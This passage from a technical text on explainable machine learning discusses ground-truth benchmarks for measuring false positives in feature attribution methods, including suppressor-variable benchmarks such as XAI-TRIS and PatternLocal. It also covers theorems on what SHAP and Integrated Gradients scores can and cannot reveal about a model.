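None of the guarantees in the last section limits how often an explanation credits the wrong feature. Researchers can measure that rate with a ground-truth benchmark, a problem built so that they know in advance which features matter. If a statistical test has a proven error rate, the benchmark shows whether that rate still holds when the proof's assumptions are only roughly true. Heuristics lack such proofs, so the measured rate may be the only error rate available for them.

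### A protocol for any method

The same steps work for any explanation method, with or without a guarantee:

1. Write down the claim that the explanation is supposed to support, and its null hypothesis.
2. Generate data in which the claim is true of some features and false of others. Include irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones, since these are the hardest to reject.
3. Train models until they predict well on new data, and check which features they use.
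4. Fix the cut-off for reporting a feature.
5. Run the method on fresh data. Count the irrelevant features it reports and the relevant ones it misses.
6. Repeat with weaker and stronger effects and correlations, including data with no effect at all.
7. Report both error rates with intervals, along with the number of data sets and trained models behind them.

If a model predicts no better than chance, even a perfect explanation of it would miss the relevant features, and the explanation method would look worse than it is.

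The cut-off for a significance test is its level. For a method that only returns scores, researchers can use the rule its users follow, such as reporting the top five features, or they can calibrate a cut-off on practice data. If they score 1,000 irrelevant features and set the cut-off at the 50th highest score, the method will report about 5% of irrelevant features in similar data. Choosing the cut-off after seeing which features are relevant would give the method an advantage that no user has.

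### Checking a nominal error rate

Suppose a test is supposed to have a false positive rate of 5%. We try it on 1,000 independent null cases, which are features whose null hypothesis we know to be true, and it reports 62 of them. The observed rate is 6.2%, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.062\times 0.938}{1000}}\approx 0.0076$$

The 95% interval around the observed 6.2% runs from about 4.7% to 7.7%. It includes the nominal rate of 5%, but it also includes 7.5%, so the check hasn't shown that the true rate is 5%. If we had found 6.2% in 10,000 cases, the interval would run from 5.7% to 6.7%, and we would conclude that the test reports too many features.

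The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 null cases come from testing 20 irrelevant features in each of 50 data sets, false positives may cluster, because one unlucky data set can produce several. With a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same data set, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to between 3.7% and 8.7%.

An estimate of power has the same kind of interval. A method that finds 160 of 200 independent relevant features has an estimated power of 80%, with an interval of about 74% to 86%.

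### Varying the correlation

A cut-off that works for independent features can fail badly for correlated ones. In a variant of the suppressor example, the noise in the second instrument, $x_2$, only partly matches the noise in the first. An analyst wants to know whether $x_2$ is associated with the outcome, which it is not. Using 100 cases, the analyst fits a linear regression of the outcome on both readings and reports $x_2$ if the absolute value of its weight exceeds 0.14.

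| Correlation between the instruments' noise | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

This method would pass a benchmark that included only the first row. If the claim were instead that the best model uses $x_2$, it would be true in every row but the first, and the same percentages in those rows would measure power.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) compares popular methods on data of this kind, across different correlations, distributions and types of model. Because the researchers know the distribution, they can also calculate exactly how the missing features depend on the known ones, and so measure the error in an estimated Shapley value. Real data sets are almost never large enough for this calculation.

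### Linear images with a suppressor

Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin has concentrated on false positives from suppressors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, Wilming, Haufe and two others turned the two instruments into pictures of 8 × 8 pixels. Each picture is a sum of three parts:

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,d\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta$$

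The class $y$ is 1 or −1, and the signal pattern $a$ has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the class. The term $\eta$ is noise. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The researchers count a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, so any importance assigned to the right half of the picture is a false positive.

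They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths, with $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 0.08. They trained linear classifiers on 800 pictures from each set and explained them with more than a dozen methods. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen important pixel higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. This probability is 0.5 for a method that guesses.

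With no signal, the classifiers were right half the time on new pictures and no explanation method did better than chance, as it should be. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect but the explanations differed widely:

| Performance at the strongest signal | Methods |
|---|---|
| Close to perfect | Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution |
| Moderate | SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, Deep Taylor decomposition |
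| Poor | LIME and permutation importance (area of about 0.6), Anchors |

Layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor decomposition both pass a network's output back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave much less importance to the lower left blob, which is pure signal, than to the upper right blob, which contains no signal.

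The measure penalises methods such as Anchors for marking only a few pixels as important, so the researchers also calculated precision at a cut-off that wrongly marks at most 10% of the unimportant pixels. If 16 of the 64 pixels were important, this cut-off would allow four false positives. A method that found all 16 would have a precision of 80%, and one that found only four would have 50%. The ranking of the methods was similar under both measures. This is the closest any of the group's benchmarks comes to a fixed false positive rate, although the researchers needed to know which pixels were important to set the cut-off.

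The benchmark favours the methods that scored best on it, because the signal pattern $a$ defines the right answer and Pattern recovers $a$ exactly with enough data. FIRM gives the same result here apart from scaling, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea to neural networks. Burns and colleagues' benchmark had a similar bias towards their own tests. PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single picture as for the whole data set, and that map barely resembled the picture. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method can explain an individual prediction.

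### When the model has learned something else

*OpenXAI* (2022) objects that such benchmarks compare an explanation of the model with facts about the data. Suppose the outcome depends only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model can learn to use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D would count as wrong. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores built into synthetic data disagree with what the trained model does.

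Haufe's group replies first that a model may use only some of the important features, so their measures penalise omissions less than false positives. This deals with a model that uses A and ignores B, but not with one that uses C and D. The group also argues that users need the highlighted features to be associated with the outcome, whatever the model uses. This is a good answer for claims about the data, but the objection stands for claims about the model. The results above don't show that LIME or SHAP misdescribed any classifier.

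A benchmark for claims about a model has to establish what the model uses. The simplest way is to write the model by hand. *XAI-Units* supplies a model with a known formula for each of its data sets and uses that formula to calculate the correct attributions relative to a stated baseline. However, hand-written models may be easier or harder to explain than trained ones.

Another way is to plant a shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. They insert words that reveal the class into the training texts, verify that the trained model relies on them, and then check whether an explanation ranks them near the top. This measures power well but false positives less well, because the model may also rely on other words.

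Researchers can also change parts of an image and treat the resulting change in the prediction as the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that this keeps the right answers close to the model's behaviour, unlike benchmarks that define them without reference to the model. But a removed part must be replaced with something, and an explanation method that uses the same replacement has an advantage, as it does with deletion scores.

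### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the linear benchmark to problems that a linear model can't solve. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris:

| Problem | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
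| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background |
| Rigid | A T or an L in any position, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed places, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

Each problem comes with three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which all pixels are independent. The second is smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, so pixels just outside a shape act as suppressors. The third is greyscale photographs from ImageNet. This makes 12 data sets of 40,000 images each.

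The researchers trained logistic regressions, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and required an accuracy of at least 80%. Average accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%. They then compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that do not use the model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers and the image itself.

No method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly all of them in the rigid and XOR problems. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the shapes had fixed positions but worse when they moved. Networks with similar accuracy could also have very different explanations, including different false positives. Each result rests on only five trained models, so the intervals for differences between networks would be wide no matter how many images the researchers explained.

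The drop in explanation quality from white to smoothed noise may be partly due to fainter shapes. To reach the required accuracy in the multiplicative and rigid problems, Clark and colleagues gave the shapes less weight with smoothed noise than with white noise. The weight fell from 0.64 to 0.04 in the multiplicative problem and from 0.575 to 0.375 in the rigid problem. In the XOR problem it was 0.1 for both types of noise, so that comparison is fairer.

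Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, experimented on small XOR images. They kept the weight of the shapes at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. As the share of smoothed noise rose, every method got worse except the one they proposed. This is better evidence that the correlations themselves worsen the methods' performance.

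### What overlap scores leave out

An edge filter doesn't use the model, so its success in XAI-TRIS can't reflect what the model uses. It succeeds because the benchmark scores explanations by their overlap with a mask of the shape, and edges are a good guide to where the shape is. Clark and colleagues advise taking the rigid results "with a pinch of salt", because the shapes had to be so prominent for the models to learn the task.

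They used three overlap scores. One of these, precision, is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. This equals one minus the share of false positives among those pixels, but no user would know how many pixels to count.

The earth mover's score treats the importance as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to spread it evenly over the mask. The score is one minus the ratio of the average distance moved to the greatest distance between two pixels, about 89 pixels here. If a map in the rigid problem highlighted a perfect copy of the shape 18 pixels from its true position, every highlighted pixel would be a false positive, but the score would still be 1 − 18/89, or about 0.8.

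Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls inside the mask. Clark and colleagues call it a direct measure of false positive attribution, but it isn't a false positive rate. Suppose the mask covers 512 of the 4,096 pixels, and compare two maps:

| Map | Importance mass accuracy | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the importance spread evenly over the mask, half over all 3,584 other pixels | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
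| Half the importance spread evenly over the mask, half over 512 other pixels | 0.5 | 14% | 100% |

The cut-off in both rows is half the importance of a pixel in the mask. In the first map, the same amount of importance is spread so thinly over the background pixels that none of them reaches the cut-off.

Scores for different problems aren't comparable either, because a map that spreads importance evenly over the image scores the fraction of the image that the mask covers. Ignoring blurred edges, that fraction is 12.5% for the two shapes in the linear problem and 1.6% for the single smaller shape in the rigid problem.

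The group defends overlap scores on the grounds that they need no cut-off and don't penalise a model for using only part of a shape. That makes them reasonable for ranking methods, but it doesn't answer the objection, because readers still can't tell from the scores how many of the reported pixels are false. Researchers who have the masks could easily also publish false positive rates and power at a few fixed cut-offs.

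### A shared platform

Papers test different explanation methods on different data, which makes their results hard to compare. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe a prototype website that addresses this. Researchers download training data and a trained model, then upload the code of their explanation method, which is ranked on a leaderboard. They cannot see the test images or their masks. Germany's national metrology institute is the planned host of the website.

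When the paper appeared, the team had tried the prototype only on XAI-TRIS. They planned to add the linear pictures and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions. The scans come from a collection of healthy brain images covering 1,007 people. The researchers place three to five round or irregular lesions on each image, and the model has to tell the two shapes apart. This keeps the anatomy real while letting the researchers know exactly where the lesions are.

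The leaderboard uses the three XAI-TRIS scores, so it doesn't show error rates. It can also be gamed easily, because the mask is the same for every image in three of the four XAI-TRIS problems. Anyone could work out the positions of the shapes from the training data and submit a program that returns the same map each time. That program would get a perfect score without running the model.

The benchmark paper says that a model should ideally learn only the patterns in the mask, but that in practice models also use suppressors. Its evidence for this comes from the explanations, which is circular if the purpose is to find out whether the explanations are right. Changing the background pixels and rerunning the model would show whether it uses suppressors, without relying on any of the competing methods.

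### Correcting local explanations for suppressors

The method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, PatternLocal, adapts Pattern to single predictions of non-linear models. It starts with the weights $w$ of a local linear explanation such as LIME. For each training case $x$, it calculates the explanation's output $\tilde y=w^\top x$, and it then scores each feature by how closely it varies with that output:

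$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

Training cases near the one being explained count for more, and $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when there are few of them.

The paper illustrates this with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a nuisance, $d$. The features are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best model multiplies $x_1-x_3$ by $x_2+x_3$, which cancels the nuisance. For a case with $s_1=1$ and $s_2=2$, the gradient of this product is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets half as much weight as $x_1$. If the signals and the nuisance are independent with variance 1, the covariance between $x_3$ and the explanation's output is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

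Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any neighbourhood that weights cases by distance alone, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set. Among nearby cases the features are less correlated, and the correction is weaker. If the weights follow a bell curve around the case, the suppressor's score depends on its width:

| Standard deviation of the weights | Size of $x_3$'s score relative to $x_1$'s |
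|---|---|
| Unlimited (all cases count equally) | 0% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| Plain gradient | 50% |

A user can therefore remove the suppressor or stay close to the case, but not fully achieve both.

On XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did much better than LIME and the gradient-based methods in the XOR and rigid problems. In the rigid problem with smoothed noise, it was no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. The researchers tuned each method's settings to match its maps as closely as possible to the ground-truth masks of separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several of the others had none. Users explaining a real model have no masks to tune against, so they would probably get worse results than the published scores.

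The results for the brain scans with artificial lesions depend heavily on the cut-off. The table shows two errors: the distance the importance has to move (as a share of the maximum) and the share of importance outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance, no cut-off | Share outside, no cut-off | Distance, importance above 0.9 | Share outside, importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
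| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | **0.102** | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.101** | **0.894** | 0.166 | **0.538** |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

Without a cut-off, PatternLocal did worse than every method in the comparison except LIME, and even the edge filters beat it. When the researchers counted only areas with an importance above 0.9, it had the smallest distance error. They argue that users often look only at the most important areas. That is fair, but the cut-off changes the ranking so much that it needs to be chosen before the results are known. Even with the cut-off, 83% of PatternLocal's remaining importance lay outside the lesions, against 54% for Integrated Gradients, partly because PatternLocal scored whole image segments, which don't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated Gradients was erratic, and often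 either mostly right or completely wrong.

The paper concludes that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The XOR results support this, but the brain scans don't.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) investigates a different remedy, removing the correlations from the data before training. For the two instruments, subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ leaves exactly $y$, so a model trained on the result doesn't need $x_2$. But the new feature combines both readings, so an explanation that highlights it doesn't show which instrument matters.

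### From synthetic problems to real ones

Synthetic test images, such as tetrominoes on noise, don't closely resemble real data such as loan applications or X-rays. Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks can validate a method only partially, because no set of synthetic problems covers every realistic situation. They consider benchmarks most useful for finding counterexamples. A single data set on which a method highlights irrelevant features disproves the claim that it never does, though good results on 12 data sets can't prove that claim. A counterexample doesn't show how often the method fails in practice, and Clark and colleagues warn that someone might reject a useful method because their benchmark is too strict.

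Human annotations on real data are a poor substitute for a known answer. The ERASER benchmark uses texts in which people have marked the words that support the right answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that even methods that score well on other measures often fail to pick out those words. As with image maps judged by eye, a mismatch doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. Haufe and colleagues add that annotators can make both kinds of error, for example by missing a real pattern that only the model has found.

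Recent results suggest that suppressors are not the only source of false positives. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a controlled study of image classifiers. According to Haufe and colleagues' summary, explanation methods mostly highlighted certain visually striking features, whether these were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training images. A benchmark that only includes suppressors would miss false positives of this kind.

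The choice of problem also affects which method looks best. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on synthetic and real tabular data and finds that none is best in every setting. It recommends that automated modelling software let users choose the method and see how accurate each has proved, instead of applying one by convention.

The linear benchmark of 2022 gives the most practical answer to the objection, recommending simulated data that resembles the application. A hospital could add artificial lesions to its own healthy scans, train its usual network to detect them, and count how often an explanation points to healthy tissue. It could then vary the lesions' size and brightness to find when explanations no longer highlight them. The error rates would still be for artificial lesions, but they would be measured on the hospital's own scanner and patients, with the cut-off its doctors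 use.

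## What attribution scores cannot reveal about a model

A benchmark can show that a method credits the wrong features in certain models, but not whether interpreting the scores better would solve the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) proved a limit on what the scores can reveal, however the user interprets them. The limit applies to a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and concerns questions about how a model responds to small changes in a feature.

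### Three models with the same scores

Suppose three banks each use a model that scores applicants' risk only on their debt payments as a share of income, and applicants are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. All three models give an applicant at 50% a risk score of 30. The table shows each model's score at five debt levels, and the scores change linearly between them.

| Model | 0% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% | Effect of a little more debt at 50% |
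|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 20 | Raises the risk score |
| B | 20 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | Lowers the risk score |
| C | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | None |

With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. All three models average 26, so the SHAP value of the applicant's debt is 30 − 26 = +4 for each. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 30 − 20 = +10 for all three.

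If the applicant pays off a little debt, the risk score goes down in model A, goes up in model B and stays the same in model C. The explanations are identical for all three models, so the applicant can't tell from them which will happen.

The sign of the scores doesn't show how a model responds to debt either. If the outputs at 0% and 100% debt were 40 instead of 20, all three models would have a SHAP value of −4 and an Integrated Gradients score of −10. If those outputs were 30, both scores would be zero, although models A and B would respond to debt around 50% exactly as before.

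### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline distribution:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

For Integrated Gradients, the baseline is usually a single input, so the average is the output for that input. A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

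$$\phi_j(af+bg,\,x)=a\,\phi_j(f,x)+b\,\phi_j(g,x)$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear and complete, as the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is linear but not complete, or to LIME, which generally isn't complete.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline distribution extends beyond the small neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine different behaviours inside that neighbourhood with different ones outside it. Functions made of a few straight pieces, like the three in the table, are flexible enough, and neural networks can easily produce them.

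Now consider any test that looks only at the scores for one case and reports whether the model has some local behaviour, such as an output that rises with debt. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with that behaviour, that it reports the behaviour. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models without the behaviour, that it correctly reports nothing. One minus the specificity is the worst false positive rate, or type I error, and one minus the sensitivity is the worst false negative rate, or type II error. (The paper's text swaps these two names.) The result is

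$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Models A and B have the same score, so the test must report a rise with the same probability $q$ for both. The sensitivity is at most $q$ because model A does rise, and the specificity is at most $1-q$ because model B doesn't, so their sum is at most 1.

The argument extends to models with many features. Suppose two models each add up a separate function of every feature and differ only in the function for debt. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear, so a feature's score is the sum of its scores for the separate functions, and it is zero for any function that ignores the feature. Every feature other than debt therefore has the same score in both models, and we can choose the debt functions so that debt does too.

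A user who ignores the scores and reports a rise with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, which is the best the theorem allows. A test that kept the false positive rate at 5% for every model in the class would detect the rise in model A at most 5% of the time. Shah and Peters reached a similar conclusion about conditional independence, but in their case the difficulty was that any finite sample of data is ambiguous. Here the scores are exact, so sampling more feature sets doesn't help.

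This limit applies to scores for a single case. If the applicant also knew the SHAP value at 55% debt (+6.5 for model A and +1.5 for model B), the direction would be obvious. But for a one-feature model, the difference between two SHAP values equals the difference between the two predictions, which anyone with access to the model could compare without SHAP.

### Averages over models

By the theorem, some pair of models will defeat any test. Such pairs might be rare, and the scores could still be right most of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over the models in a simple class of polynomials, and show that the score's sign is wrong about the model's local direction at least a quarter of the time. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the scores could still be better than chance. The proof assumes that the feature averages zero in the baseline distribution.

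Any such average depends on which models we consider and how we weight them. It can also depend on the case. Take models of the form $f(x)=ax+bx^2$, where the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The SHAP value and the slope are

$$\phi = ax+b\,(x^2-1), \qquad f'(x)=a+2bx$$

The sign of a feature's SHAP value doesn't always show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose a model computes $f(x)=ax+bx^2$ from a single feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x=1$ the SHAP value is $a$ and the slope is $a+2b$, so if $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the SHAP value is +1 even though a small increase in $x$ lowers the output. The sign is least reliable for typical values of $x$. If we draw $a$ and $b$ independently from a standard normal distribution, the SHAP value and the slope have different signs 50% of the time at $x=0$, 35% of the time at $x=1$ and only 6%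 of the time at $x=3$.

Networks trained on real data are more relevant test cases than random polynomials. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested explanation methods on two tasks. One was recourse, which means working out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. The other was identifying spurious features, which requires knowing whether the model responds to a feature at all. Researchers can find the right answers for both tasks by changing the feature and running the network again.

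SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, with ROC curves close to the diagonal. This is stronger evidence against using them for these tasks than the theorem alone, because nobody designed the networks to mislead an explanation method. But eighty networks can't represent every model in use, and the methods could rank differently on another task.

The gradient and LIME did better in some of these comparisons, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* helps explain why. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. A gradient describes an extremely small neighbourhood, and LIME can use a narrow one. In the example with three banks, the gradient at 50% debt is +0.5 for model A, −0.5 for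 model B and 0 for model C, which is what the applicant needs to know. SHAP also averages over applicants with no debt and applicants who spend everything on it, whose scores are little help in estimating the effect of a small change at 50%.

### Asking the model directly

Once the question is specific enough to have a right answer, changing the feature and rerunning the model is often the simplest way to answer it. At 55% debt, models A, B and C return 32.5, 27.5 and 30, so one extra run is enough to tell them apart.

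Real models may be less regular, so Bilodeau and colleagues propose a test with several random queries. It checks whether changing a feature within a range of length $\delta$ can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The null hypothesis is that no change within the range raises it at all. The test draws $n$ random values from the range, runs the model on each, and reports an effect if any output is higher than the original.

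This test never produces a false positive, because under the null hypothesis no value in the range gives a higher output. Its power depends on how steep the model can be. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and somewhere in the range it rises by $\varepsilon$, it must stay above its original level for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that peak. Each random value therefore lands in this stretch with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and

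$$\text{power} \ge 1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is $1-0.6^n$. The formula holds when the peak is at least $\varepsilon/L$ from both ends of the range. If the peak is at one end, only one side of the stretch counts, and the bound drops to $1-0.8^n$.

| Queries | Guaranteed power, peak well inside the range | Guaranteed power, peak at the edge |
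|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Even with the peak at the edge, five queries give a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 100%. A test based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores with the same worst-case sensitivity could have a specificity of at most 33%.

The test has to count any rise above the original output, because counting only rises of more than $\varepsilon$ would miss a model whose output peaks at exactly $\varepsilon$ above the original. Counting any rise means the test may also report one much smaller than $\varepsilon$, which satisfies neither hypothesis. A user who considers tiny rises harmless would need a cut-off between zero and $\varepsilon$, and more queries to reach the same power.

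The weak point is the assumed maximum slope $L$, because users rarely know how steep a neural network can be. If the true maximum slope is 10 instead of 1, the stretch above the original output may cover only 4% of the range, and five queries guarantee a power of only 18%. The test produces no false positives whatever the value of $L$, because it reports an effect only when the user has seen an input that raises the output. When it reports no effect, how far the user can trust that result depends on whether the assumed slope is right.

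The number of queries needed grows quickly when a question involves several features at once. Suppose a rise appears only when ten features change together. A random draw then finds it only if all ten new values land in the correct 40% of their ranges, which happens about once in 9,500 draws ($0.4^{10}$). Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries, which by the same calculation gives a power of about 88%. If the peak is in a corner of the range, the number of queries can grow about a thousandfold.

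Testing ten features separately, with the others held fixed, takes only 50 queries at five per feature, far fewer than the 1,024 sets of features that an exact Shapley calculation uses. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore decide which combinations of features matter before running the model.

All this requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant doesn't have. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a third-party auditor, or a group of users, who can query decisions together with their explanations, pool them, and check whether they are consistent. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which can be impractically large when there are many features. A local explanation applies only to cases near the one it explains. If it covers a tenth of each feature's range, and applicants are spread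 evenly and independently, it will cover another random applicant one time in ten with a single feature, but one time in ten billion with ten. The auditor will then rarely find two cases close enough to contradict each other.

### What the worst case leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows enough about the model to rule out one member of each misleading pair. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can work out a feature's weight from its SHAP value, unless the feature's value is exactly average.

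Weaker knowledge can help too. Suppose an auditor knows that a bank's model uses only debt and that its output either never falls or never rises as debt increases, but not which. A positive Integrated Gradients score from a baseline of zero then proves that the output never falls. This auditor could rule out Models A and B, because the output of each rises in some places and falls in others. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether a small increase in debt from 50% would raise the output, since the curve could be flat there.

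Models that predict well can still have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares the explanations of accurate models from different classes, such as decision trees, linear models and neural networks. Among models trained on the same split of the data, explanations from the same class had a correlation of 1.000, but those from different classes often disagreed. A larger study of 93,510 comparisons also found a large gap between classes. Neural networks were an exception, because their explanations also varied within the class.

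A tree and a linear model can both be accurate on the same data and make similar predictions while depending on different features. Their explanations can therefore disagree and both be correct. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* concludes that choosing a model also means choosing which features will appear as the reasons for its predictions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to prove a separate result, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. ("Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up to the prediction.) Take the bank that records income in both pounds and pence. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the first entry and the other on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change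 between runs, while one that stays the same is wrong about one of the models unless it ties the two entries, which makes it incomplete. The proof assumes little more than that such equally good models exist.

A ranking that changes after retraining is a problem for a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the data, but not for an auditor of one particular model, because retraining changes the model too. This theorem therefore limits claims that go beyond a single trained model, whereas the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what one can learn from the scores even about a single model.

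A SHAP value of +4 correctly measures how far the applicant's debt moves the prediction from the average, and the theorem is no objection to using it for that purpose. Defenders of SHAP and Integrated Gradients could reply that these methods were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes this view of failures in general, and attributes each one to asking a method a question it was not designed to answer. But people often use attribution scores for recourse and to search for spurious features, and blaming the user instead of the method does not make the scores any more useful for these purposes.

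### When an explanation is informative

Since the theorem concerns particular questions about local behaviour, it leaves open whether a score reveals anything else about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define informativeness without choosing a task. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, based on what the user already knows. They then compare the functions that agree with the model's prediction for the case, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, with those that also have the same explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. An explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

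$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{F})=E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. We draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, label each one 1 or −1 by a coin toss $\sigma_i$, and look for the function in the class that best matches the labels. A class with only one function scores 0 on average, and a class that can fit any labels scores 1 if its outputs lie between −1 and 1.

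If a model is known to be linear, its prediction and gradient at one case determine it completely. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at a given case rules out only the trees that jump exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit noise as well as the full set could. An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but gives the user no new information.

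Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
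| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual: some case with a different outcome | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual: the nearest case with a different outcome | – | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

If we know only that a model is differentiable, we can't infer anything about its output elsewhere from its gradient at one point, because we can't rule out small, rapid ripples. For example, the function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line with slope 1, but its gradient, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at 47% of points.

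The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP averages over much of the data. With ten features, its scores provide only ten equations for the 1,023 unknown averages behind them. A sufficiently deep tree can match all the scores and still fit any labels at a finite set of other points. This is true even for models that add up a separate function of each feature. For these models, a SHAP value is exactly the feature's contribution minus its average contribution, so it is correct by its own definition but doesn't show how the model behaves at those other points.

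Correlated features further limit what attribution scores can reveal. If two features are always equal in real data, a developer can change the model's outputs for inputs where they differ without affecting any real prediction. Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on those unrealistic inputs, so its scores can change even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same.

The last two pairs of rows in the table show how informative explanations differ from uninformative ones when the class is large. An anchor with 100% precision fixes the outcome over a whole region, and so does the nearest counterfactual, because every closer case must have the original outcome. Neither is easy to get in practice. The Anchors software estimates precision from a sample, and counterfactual software typically searches for a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest.

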